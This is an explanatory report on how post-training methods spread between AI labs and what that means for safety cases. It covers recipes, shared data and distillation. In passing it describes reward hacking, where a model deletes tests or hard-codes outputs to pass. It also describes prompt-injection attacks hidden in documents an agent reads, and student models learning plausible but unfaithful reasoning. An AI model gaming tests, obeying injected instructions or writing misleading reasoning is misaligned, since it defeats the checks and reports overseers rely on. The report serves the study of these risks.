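# How post-training recipes spread between AI labs, and what that means for safety assurance

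## What a post-training recipe is and what a safety claim rests on

Post-training is the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. It turns a model that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions, refuses some requests and carries out tasks. A post-training recipe is the ordered set of stages, algorithms, data sources and settings that a lab uses to do this. Different labs' recipes overlap in many places, and methods spread between labs in several ways. One lab publishes a paper, another downloads the model it describes, and a third trains on that model's answers.

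The overlap raises two questions about safety. Do shared methods make models from different labs fail in the same ways? And if a lab has good evidence that its model is safe, is that any evidence that a model someone else builds with the same recipe is safe?

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, a lab feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the network's parameters (its weights) to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. The resulting base model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order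 and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, the same base model after post-training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Tülu 3 is a convenient model to follow through the stages because the Allen Institute for AI released its data, code and intermediate models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) documents the whole pipeline. The model was trained on questions like this one: A baker needs 30 eggs, and eggs come in boxes of 12. How many boxes should the baker buy? The correct answer is three. The model responses described below are imagined for illustration, but the data and scores are Tülu 3's own. A base model might well continue with another exercise, about flour, instead of answering.

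In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts with good answers. The Tülu team used about 940,000 prompts. For mathematics, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generate roughly 220,000 problems with step-by-step solutions. After this stage, the model answers the egg question in the same step-by-step form: 30 divided by 12 is 2.5, and boxes come whole, so the answer is 3.

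Preference training works on whole answers. The team collected competing answers to each prompt, some from their own half-finished model and some from others, and a language model acting as judge picked the better of each pair. Both answers to the egg question may arrive at 3, and the judge may favour the one that explains the rounding. In the older version of this stage, a lab trains a reward model to predict such choices and then adjusts the assistant, written $\pi$, to maximise

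$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the stage. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Labs include the term because $r$ only approximates what people want, and a model trained hard enough to maximize it will produce bad answers that score well. Tülu 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the same objective directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

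Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. The model writes many answers to the egg question, the program compares each final number with 3, and training makes the matching answers more likely. An answer that reaches 3 by mistake gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning. The gap between reward and sound work is wider with code. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a course page, describes a model that gets its reward for passing tests by deleting the tests or writing the expected outputs into the program, which researchers call reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training runs, summarizes the stages as SFT teaching form, preference training teaching taste, and RLVR teaching judgment against a program.

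Lambert and colleagues scored their models after every stage. The table gives the models' results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school problems like the egg question, and their average over six safety tests. Higher scores are better on both.

| Tülu 3 model | GSM8K after SFT, DPO, RLVR | Safety after SFT, DPO, RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 76.2, 84.3, 87.6 | 93.1, 87.2, 85.5 |
| 70B | 91.1, 93.5, 93.5 | 94.4, 89.0, 88.3 |
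| 405B | 93.6, 94.2, 95.5 | 87.7, 85.5, 86.7 |

Mathematics scores rose and safety scores mostly fell. Using the 8B model's safety score after SFT for the finished model would have overstated that model's score by almost eight points.

The remaining method is distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In *Lecture 7* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert separates the technical sense of the word, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, from the everyday sense, in which it trains on text the teacher wrote. Tülu 3 was a distilled model in the everyday sense from its first stage, since GPT-4o had written the solutions. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to the egg question and the teacher scores it token by token. If the student rounds 2.5 down, it is corrected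 at that step, whereas RLVR would only mark the final answer wrong.

On-policy distillation appeals partly because it takes less compute. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team in which reinforcement learning brought a model to 67.6% on a competition mathematics test using 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% using about 1,800. Unlike copying plain text, token-by-token scoring requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, which favours its use within one lab's family of models.

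### A recipe and a run of it

A lab produces a model by running a recipe on a base model, with random starting values and a random data order. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran one recipe three times to make a model reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, the number that determines those starting values and that order. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. The lowest-scoring model also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. All three models reasoned in Greek, so that property came from the recipe, while the test score varied with the run. A single run would not have shown this difference.

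Seeds do not always matter this much. Five SFT runs of Tülu 3 8B scored within 0.3 points of each other, while three runs at 70B averaged 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6, and the team kept the best. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five runs for each pairing of base model and data set. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. That model has only one billion parameters, so the result doesn't show the typical spread at a large lab.

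The base model makes a bigger difference. When Lambert and colleagues trained two base models on the same SFT data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on a hard mathematics benchmark and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. Researchers still disagree about how much of a finished model comes from its recipe. According to what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, post-training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. If so, two labs that use the same recipe on different base models have less in common than it seems. But Lambert expects the theory to hold only for light recipes. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, the model that made RLVR famous, took about 5% as much compute as pretraining, and that share has been growing in later models.

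Recipes also change when other labs adopt them. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training that closely follows Tülu 3's three stages, but with a different base model and added Korean, Japanese and Chinese data graded by a Qwen model. The order of stages and the algorithms are the same as Tülu 3's, but anything that depends on the data is only partly the same. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that by 2026 several labs were training many specialist models and distilling them into one, so the stages above are now often part of a larger recipe.

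### What can pass from one lab to another

"The same recipe" is a loose phrase that can mean labs share one or more of five things: the algorithm, the training data, a teacher model's outputs, the trained weights, or working practices together with the suppliers and software behind them. Sharing each one can spread different failures.

A training algorithm can itself introduce a bias. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, has the model write several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. In its original form, it also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Verma credits the work on a later variant, Dr. GRPO, with finding and removing this bias.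 Any lab that used the original formula introduced the bias into its training, regardless of its data.

Data sets pass their gaps and contamination on to the models trained on them. Lambert and colleagues checked public data sets against their own tests and found overlap in several popular ones. They removed 11.3% of one mathematics set, and 5.4% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, because of overlap with safety tests. Any lab that trained on the unfiltered WildChat and then ran those safety tests could get an inflated score.

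Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which student models picked up a teacher model's style and confidence without its accuracy, so a student might write a well laid out solution with a wrong answer. Preference data written by models have a related weakness. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many examples, but systematic bias does not, and it reaches every model trained on the same judge model's preferences.

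Anyone who builds on trained weights inherits nearly everything in them, including flaws from pretraining. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that susceptibility to particular jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's refusals) correlated at 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run and at 0.811 between separate pretraining runs on the same data. Labs also share the weights of reward models, which grade answers during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses a publicly available reward model to score open-ended answers and adds a penalty for excessive length. Others who train with that reward model also get its preferences, whether or not they add the penalty.

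Practices and suppliers are the hardest to see from outside. The Tülu team noticed that its models trained worse with its main software than with another set-up, and traced the problem largely to how Transformers, a widely used library, averaged the models' errors. When a run processed examples in separate pieces, the library weighted each example equally but should have weighted each token equally. Each token in a 10-token answer therefore counted a hundred times as much as each token in a 1,000-token answer. No recipe would list this fault, and labs with nothing else in common could have had it.

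### What a safety claim consists of

A safety claim is a statement that a given model, in a given use, stays within a stated level of risk, together with the evidence for it. Its most developed form is the safety case, which British nuclear engineers introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the standard definition, which requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a large chatbot that anyone with a free account can use, with an AI monitor that flags suspected abuse to staff. The developer would argue that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The developer would have to write a new case once later improvements to the model exceeded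 a preset allowance.

A safety claim applies to a particular model version in a particular setting, and it rests on tests, safeguards, and an argument that joins them. If any of these change, the claim may no longer hold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of one of Anthropic's risk reports from February 2026, notes that the report's claims covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a fresh risk assessment before a significant update, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

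A model can be used in a setting that lacks its usual safeguards, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts, from the company's own later report, that those classifiers did not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside workers gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A safety claim that relied on the classifiers would have been wrong there, however well the model had done in testing.

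Tests also have a weakness, because developers tune their models against them. Lambert and colleagues kept a set of unseen tests to measure how much they had done this, but the set covered every skill they had targeted except safety.

A safety claim also needs an argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion, because even genuine measurements can fail to support a claim. In its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible" and excludes harms in which deliberate human misuse plays the central part. That conclusion has a stated scope, so readers can check whether the evidence supports it. METR checked Anthropic's separate argument about automated research and concluded that the evidence did not support its conclusion. Among other problems, the argument relied on a survey about model use that, in METR's view, provided little evidence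 about the overall level of risk.

Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must be about outcomes, so it is not enough to show that a developer followed a standard or used the best available techniques. Feakins and colleagues put more emphasis on how a system is developed, which would include the post-training recipe. They criticize AI developers for testing a finished model, finding nothing wrong and calling it safe. Aircraft, they argue, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because test planes fail to crash.

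the two positions are compatible. The way a lab trained a model can be part of the evidence, but the conclusion has to be about the model.

Research on training methods usually supports the claim that a method tends to reduce harm, meaning that the rate of harmful behaviour is lower on average with the method than without it. When Lambert and colleagues removed the safety data from Tülu 3's SFT stage, the 8B model's safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills barely changed. That is good evidence that the data reduce harm, at least on those tests and that base model. The claim that a particular model is safe enough is different, because it means that the model's rate of harmful behaviour in one setting is below a limit that somebody has set and defended. A method could reduce harm in every model that uses it and still leave all of them above the limit.

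### What evidence could answer the two questions

If models built by one recipe fail on the same inputs, testing one of them helps us learn about the others, but a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all, and switching to a rival's model offers little protection. If they fail on different inputs, switching helps more, but each model needs its own tests. Whether they fail on the same inputs may also depend on the kind of failure, as it did for the three Greek models.

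No single kind of evidence settles this, so we have to judge each kind by what it can show about either question. A lab's technical report can establish that two models share an algorithm, but not whether they fail together. Controlled experiments can change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, though mostly on models much smaller than the ones people use. Comparisons of released models have the right scale, but it is hard to separate the effects of a shared recipe from those of shared pretraining text or a shared teacher. An incident at two labs shows that a failure can recur, but gives little evidence of how often. Rules show when a regulator or developer will accept evidence about one model in support of a safety claim about another, but not whether they should.

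## The published record: which recipes labs say they use

Most of what outsiders know about post-training recipes comes from the technical reports that labs publish with their models. Read in date order, these reports show when a method first appeared and which labs used it afterwards. Lambert and Timbers drew up such a sequence for 2022 to June 2026, and nearly all the models in it have downloadable weights. The sequence includes OpenAI once, at the start, and omits Anthropic and Google. The survey describes the closed recipes of 2024 only as "many stages of RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which is too little detail to compare with other recipes. The history that follows therefore mostly covers the open labs.

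### From InstructGPT to Olmo 3

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in March 2022. People wrote example answers for SFT and compared different answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons. It then trained the language model to score higher on the reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

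Meta's Llama 2 had the same parts in July 2023, but Meta repeated the reinforcement learning over several rounds. Each round began with rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and trains on the ones that score best, and ended with PPO. Meta also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A year later, for Llama 3, it dropped PPO. It used the reward model only to filter answers, trained with SFT and DPO, and ran six rounds, starting each new round from the best models of the previous one.

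Tülu 3 brought reinforcement learning back in November 2024 as a third stage after SFT and DPO, and named it RLVR. Two months later, DeepSeek made that kind of training the main part of its recipe. It first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT, then used the result to seed reasoning in the full run. R1 went through a short SFT stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, SFT on the best of the resulting answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, had already combined SFT with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so R1 differed mainly in how much it relied on reinforcement learning.

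*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute combined the two recipes in its next family of models. The institute kept Tülu 3's three stages, based the last one on R1's algorithm, and extended the automatic checks beyond mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning produced larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. Other open reasoning projects had copied less of the sequence. OpenThoughts3, for example, used only SFT.

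| Released | Model | New in its recipe | A later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | SFT, then a reward model, then PPO | Llama 2, after 16 months |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | A separate reward model for safety | DeepSeek-R1, after 18 months |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 | DPO in place of PPO | Tülu 3, after 4 months |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | RLVR as a named third stage | Olmo 3, after 13 months |
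| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning as the main stage | Olmo 3, after 11 months |
| January 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash | Several specialist teachers distilled into one student | DeepSeek V4, after 3 months |

Six rows are too few to conclude from the last column that recipes are spreading faster. The gap between two release dates is also weak evidence of when the second lab started work or whether it got the idea from the first.

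### GRPO, the algorithm behind R1

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a 2024 paper on mathematics, a year before R1. With PPO, a lab trains a second network to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out, so that the model can learn from results that are better or worse than expected. GRPO does without that network, since it compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. If a group of $G$ answers earns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, answer $i$ gets the advantage

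$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a PPO-style limit on the size of each step.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a prompt, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer then has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Labs choose their training problems accordingly. For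 one of its coding models, NVIDIA removed every problem the model had solved in all eight tries, which left about 3,500.

The formula takes the rewards as given, so a reader who knows only that two labs use GRPO doesn't know what either one rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO in which a program can check the answer to every prompt, so the developers never needed a reward model. DeepSeek V4's specialists also learn by GRPO, but where no program can check the answer, the model being trained grades the attempts using a written rubric. The two recipes use nearly the same update rule but reward very different things.

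### Many teachers, one student

By late 2025 labs were training one model on mathematics, code, search, tool use and conversation at once, and gains in one area kept causing losses in another. DeepSeek dealt with this in V3.2 (December 2025) by training six specialists, fine-tuning one model on their outputs and finishing with a single mixed round of GRPO. A month later Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), another way to combine specialists.

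Xiaomi starts with general SFT. It then trains separate teachers, most of them by reinforcement learning, for coding, search, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The last stage is on-policy distillation, with the prompt's subject determining which teacher scores the student's answer. At each position in that answer the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ towards the teacher's, $\pi_T$, by reducing the reverse KL divergence:

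$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. Suppose a student answering the egg question again has written that 30 divided by 12 is 2.5 and is about to give the number of boxes. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to "2" and 0.4 to "3", while the mathematics teacher assigns 0.1 to "2" and 0.9 to "3". The divergence is $0.6\log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4\log(0.4/0.9) \approx 0.75$. In Xiaomi's version, the token the student writes gets an advantage equal to the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is $-1.79$ for "2" and $+0.81$ for "3". By default, Xiaomi also adds an ordinary reward for a correct final answer.

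The order of the two models in the KL formula changes what the student is penalized for. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it mainly penalizes the student for writing things the teacher would not. A student can score well on it while missing some of the teacher's less common outputs. Forward KL reverses the order and penalizes the student for missing what the teacher would write.

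Eight more reports published between April and November 2026 describe the method, though not all of them use the term for the same procedure. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used more than ten teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) followed in July and August, and then came *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Micius-Flash* (2026).

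| Report | Month in 2026 | Teachers | What training reduces or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | January | About 6 | Reverse KL on the tokens written, plus a reward for correct answers |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | April | More than 10 | Reverse KL over the whole vocabulary |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | June | More than 10 | Reverse KL on the tokens written, in two rounds |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | July | 12 | Reverse KL over the whole vocabulary and nothing else |
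| *Motif 3* | August | 7 | Teacher's log probability of the tokens written, with answer-checking switched off |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | September | 2 | Reverse KL, with the student's own starting point as one teacher |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | November | 2 | Reverse KL over the whole vocabulary |
| *Micius-Flash* | November | 4 | Forward KL on the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens, with the rest lumped together |

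Some of these differences have practical reasons. DeepSeek says it computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary because estimates from single tokens are noisy and often make training unstable. But Micius-Flash pushes its student in the opposite direction from the other models, even though the method has the same name.

DeepSeek and Xiaomi could both have arrived at MOPD from the same published work, although the dates suggest that the method spread from Xiaomi. *DeepSeek-V4* credits on-policy distillation to academic work from 2024 and to the Thinking Machines article, which Xiaomi also cites. DeepSeek already had specialist models by December 2025 and needed only to change how it merged them.

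How much of a teacher's skill reaches the student varies a lot. NVIDIA found that distillation closed 90% of the gap between student and teacher on a benchmark of telecom customer service, 67% on web research, and 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On command-line tasks the student overtook its teacher. NVIDIA attributes the 17% result to the reasoning teacher having learned from text the student had never seen. The student rarely wrote anything like that text, so the teacher was assessing unfamiliar attempts. On a test of office work, the student scored 46.7 with a short round of SFT on a teacher's own data and 35.3 without it. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) avoids part of the problem by branching every specialist off the same student and measuring how often student and teacher favour the same next tokens. MOPD in this form merges a lab's own closely related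 models, so the procedure spreads between labs, not the models.

### Labs that chose other designs

Several large recipes from 2026 don't fit the pattern. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1, released in June, with three specialist reinforcement learning runs, then SFT on the specialists' written solutions, then one more reinforcement learning run. Lambert and Timbers place it closer to R1 than to DeepSeek V4, though in their own outline it also looks much like V3.2. GLM-5, released in February, went through reinforcement learning first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general behaviour, with distillation between the stages to preserve earlier skills. Kimi K2.5, from January, had text-only SFT followed by reinforcement learning on text and images together. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of MOPD in its report, but its developers may still have done something similar.

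NVIDIA used MOPD for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for its sibling model, Lightning, though the same report covers both.

Labs also differ on smaller settings. In the second SFT stage of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA gives every conversation equal weight regardless of length, because long outputs had been dominating training. The Tülu team had earlier treated almost the same weighting as a bug.

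### Where safety training sits

Nearly all of these recipes cover safety, but in different places and in very different amounts of detail. Llama 2 had a separate safety reward model. R1 did too, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), which summarizes what developers have documented about four open reasoning models. DeepSeek trained R1's safety reward model on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe and used it in R1's later reinforcement learning.

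The Allen Institute reports more than most labs. About 4% of the SFT prompts for its 7B reasoning model concern safety, and it gives a safety average after each stage. For the 32B model, the average rose from 64.8 after SFT to 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3, the same three stages had mostly lowered safety scores. The base models, data and style of answer had all changed in between, so it is unclear which change reversed the trend, but the order of stages alone doesn't determine whether safety improves. The institute later extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same data set, and the safety average rose to 83.6. A summary of the recipe would probably leave out the number of steps.

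*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) examined Dolci, the public data behind Olmo 3, and found examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. Performance on jailbreak benchmarks such as HarmBench and XSTest got worse through DPO, although Olmo 3's own safety average rose slightly at that step. An average can rise even when results on some kinds of attack get worse. Anyone who reuses Dolci also takes on the unsafe examples, but because the data are public, they can at least look for them.

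In the MOPD recipes, one specialist teacher tends to handle safety. Xiaomi's safety teacher learns from a language model that grades answers against detailed rubrics. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, an alignment teacher supplied 30% of the distillation. Instella-MoE has no safety teacher. Its teachers are an expert in following instructions and a frozen copy of the model as it stood after DPO, so only that copy could pass on whatever safety behaviour the model had by then. The chapters of *DeepSeek-V4* on post-training and evaluation describe no safety stage and give no safety scores. Readers can't tell from the report whether DeepSeek did safety training, though it may well have, since more than ten teachers covered "various domains".

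Dividing the work like this has a possible drawback that the reports don't discuss. In most of these recipes, one teacher supervises each answer, and the developers choose that teacher by subject. If a harmful request arrives as a coding task, it could go to the coding teacher, and the safety teacher would have no influence on the answer. How often this happens depends on how labs sort prompts and how much safety training each specialist had before it specialized, and the reports give little detail on either.

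NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes an agentic safety teacher for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while working. The user makes an innocent request, and the model opens a document, such as a CV or a support ticket, that contains an instruction to delete or leak something. A program marks the model as successful if it never makes the tool call the attacker wanted. To get difficult examples, NVIDIA had one model rewrite each hidden instruction until another, Nemotron 3 Nano, followed it. The training set therefore consists of attacks that work on Nano, which may differ from those that would work on another lab's model.

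The main results from Xiaomi and NVIDIA don't show whether the student model learned its safety teacher's behavior. Xiaomi compares student and teacher on 12 benchmarks and NVIDIA on 11, and none of them tests refusals, jailbreaks or prompt injection. NVIDIA's transfer rates ranged from 17% to above 100%, so a good score for the safety teacher would be weak evidence about the finished model.

Microsoft did the opposite and kept safety in the main training loop. Its technical report (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes in-house safety benchmarks and attacks on the model by testers throughout development. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* explains that complying with an unsafe request and refusing a harmless one both count as defects in a single reward, weighted by the severity of the potential harm. Another lab could adopt this design from the description, but it would have to decide for itself how severe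 each harm is, and those decisions determine much of how the model behaves.

### Shared specifications and shared prompts

Labs do adopt safety methods that others publish, sometimes in part. In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe an SFT stage, in which the model learns to recall the policy and reason from it, and a reinforcement learning stage with a judge that takes safety into account. OpenAI used the method for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. By April 2026 *Nemotron 3 Super* was citing the same method as the framework for its safety data. NVIDIA sorts each prompt into a response mode, such as offering a helpline, refusing with a short explanation, or answering the harmless part of a request and ignoring the rest. It then generates reasoning that explains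 what is unsafe about the prompt, followed by an answer based on that reasoning. A classifier removes any answer that still looks unsafe.

NVIDIA adopted deliberative alignment for Nemotron about 16 months after OpenAI published it, but took less of the method than the name suggests. NVIDIA uses its own policy, and the passage that credits OpenAI's framework covers only SFT data and includes no equivalent of OpenAI's judge. Evidence that deliberative alignment works in gpt-oss would be some evidence about whether the general idea works in Nemotron, but it would not show whether NVIDIA's response modes are the right ones.

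The influence of constitutional AI is harder to trace. Anthropic published the method in 2022, in which a model criticizes and compares answers according to a written list of principles. Similar methods are now common. NVIDIA has a reward model that judges pairs of answers by whatever principles it is given, and both Xiaomi and DeepSeek grade open-ended answers against rubrics. None of the three credits constitutional AI where it describes these methods, so the resemblance could come from indirect influence, or the idea could have been obvious once models became good judges.

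Reuse of data sets is easier to trace. Olmo 3 reuses Tülu 3's safety prompts, which come from three public collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA lists four other collections (Nemotron Content Safety v2, Gretel Safety Alignment v1, Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K) and new synthetic prompts. NVIDIA reused the resulting 45,000 examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra and added about 15,000 translated examples in each of six languages, for a total of around 135,000. The Allen Institute's list and NVIDIA's have no safety collection in common, so the reuse in these reports is mainly within a lab, from one generation of models to the next.

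Datasets with different names can still share a source, though. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a study of how harmful intent shows up inside a model's layers, acknowledges that WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both draw on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A system trained on one and tested on the other therefore has an advantage. To measure this advantage, the researchers selected 412 test prompts that shared little wording with the training set and used types of attack absent from it. Their detector did modestly worse on these. A WildJailbreak score from a lab that trained on Tülu 3's safety prompts would raise the same concern more strongly, because those prompts include some from WildJailbreak itself.

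Models trained on the same prompts may also learn from different answers. When the Allen Institute reused the Tülu 3 prompts for Olmo 3, it had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and responses to them. Another lab's model therefore wrote the examples from which Olmo 3 learned how to handle dangerous requests.

### Building on released weights

That was possible because DeepSeek had released R1's weights. An open-weight release lets other labs train the model further or run it to produce training data.

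DeepSeek fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on roughly 800,000 samples from R1 and released the resulting models. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that neither model had any reinforcement learning and that DeepSeek documents no safety training for them, although R1 itself was trained with a safety reward model. Any caution the two models have must come from their base models or from R1's samples. In the Allen Institute's tests, the Qwen-based model had a safety average of 54.0, against 70.7 for Olmo 3's 7B reasoning model. OpenThinker3 7B, which was post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning, scored 31.6. The base models differ, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the missing safety stage, but they are consistent with the idea that a lab can copy the reasoning part of a recipe without the safety part.

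Commercial products based on R1 followed quickly. In February 2025, a month after R1 came out, the search company Perplexity released and sold access to R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Because Perplexity had deliberately changed part of the behaviour of DeepSeek's model, R1 1776 was a different model for the purposes of a safety claim.

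The second use, generating data, is now routine at a large scale. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used answers from DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax, Qwen and gpt-oss models, including about 3.7 million mathematics samples from two versions of DeepSeek V3.2. NVIDIA trained the model's reasoning teacher on solutions from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released about two months before the NVIDIA report. Some data came from other labs' models indirectly. A third party used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to generate OpenResearcher, a public set of more than 97,000 web research sessions, and NVIDIA kept the roughly 21,700 sessions that it could use commercially.

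Labs know that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up unwanted traits from them. The Allen Institute filtered out responses that mentioned other developers, had too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning. Such filters catch only what someone thought to look for. To avoid the problem, Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from any third party's models, according to its *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*. It argues that a developer who can't account for what shaped a model can't fully understand how it behaves. NVIDIA's list of teachers at least lets outsiders see which other models to check for a shared flaw. Labs that copy a closed model's answers without permission have good reason not to publish such a list.

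## Spread without publication: copied outputs, leaks, suppliers and staff

When a lab trains on a closed model's answers without permission, most of the public evidence comes from the company that owns the model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, split very unevenly among the three labs.

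| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | What the lab reportedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Agentic coding, tool use |

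DeepSeek is the best known of the three but had by far the fewest exchanges, at 150,000. Those would be a modest SFT set compared with the 800,000 samples DeepSeek drew from R1. They could be more useful for grading, because R1's safety reward model was trained on only 106,000 prompts. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may cover far fewer tasks, because if an exchange is one request and one reply, an agent could use dozens of them on a single coding task.

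### What the labs reportedly wanted from Claude

Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. In the objective for preference training, Claude's grade replaces $r(x,y)$, the reward model's score. The student model writes its own answers and learns to favor those Claude would grade highly. If Claude grades long or confident answers too generously, the student can pick up that bias without training on any text Claude wrote.

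Other prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the step-by-step reasoning behind it. The resulting reasoning is plausible but may not match how Claude reached the answer. A student model trained on many such texts learns to write plausible reasoning, so its chain of thought may mislead anyone who later reads it to see what the model is doing.

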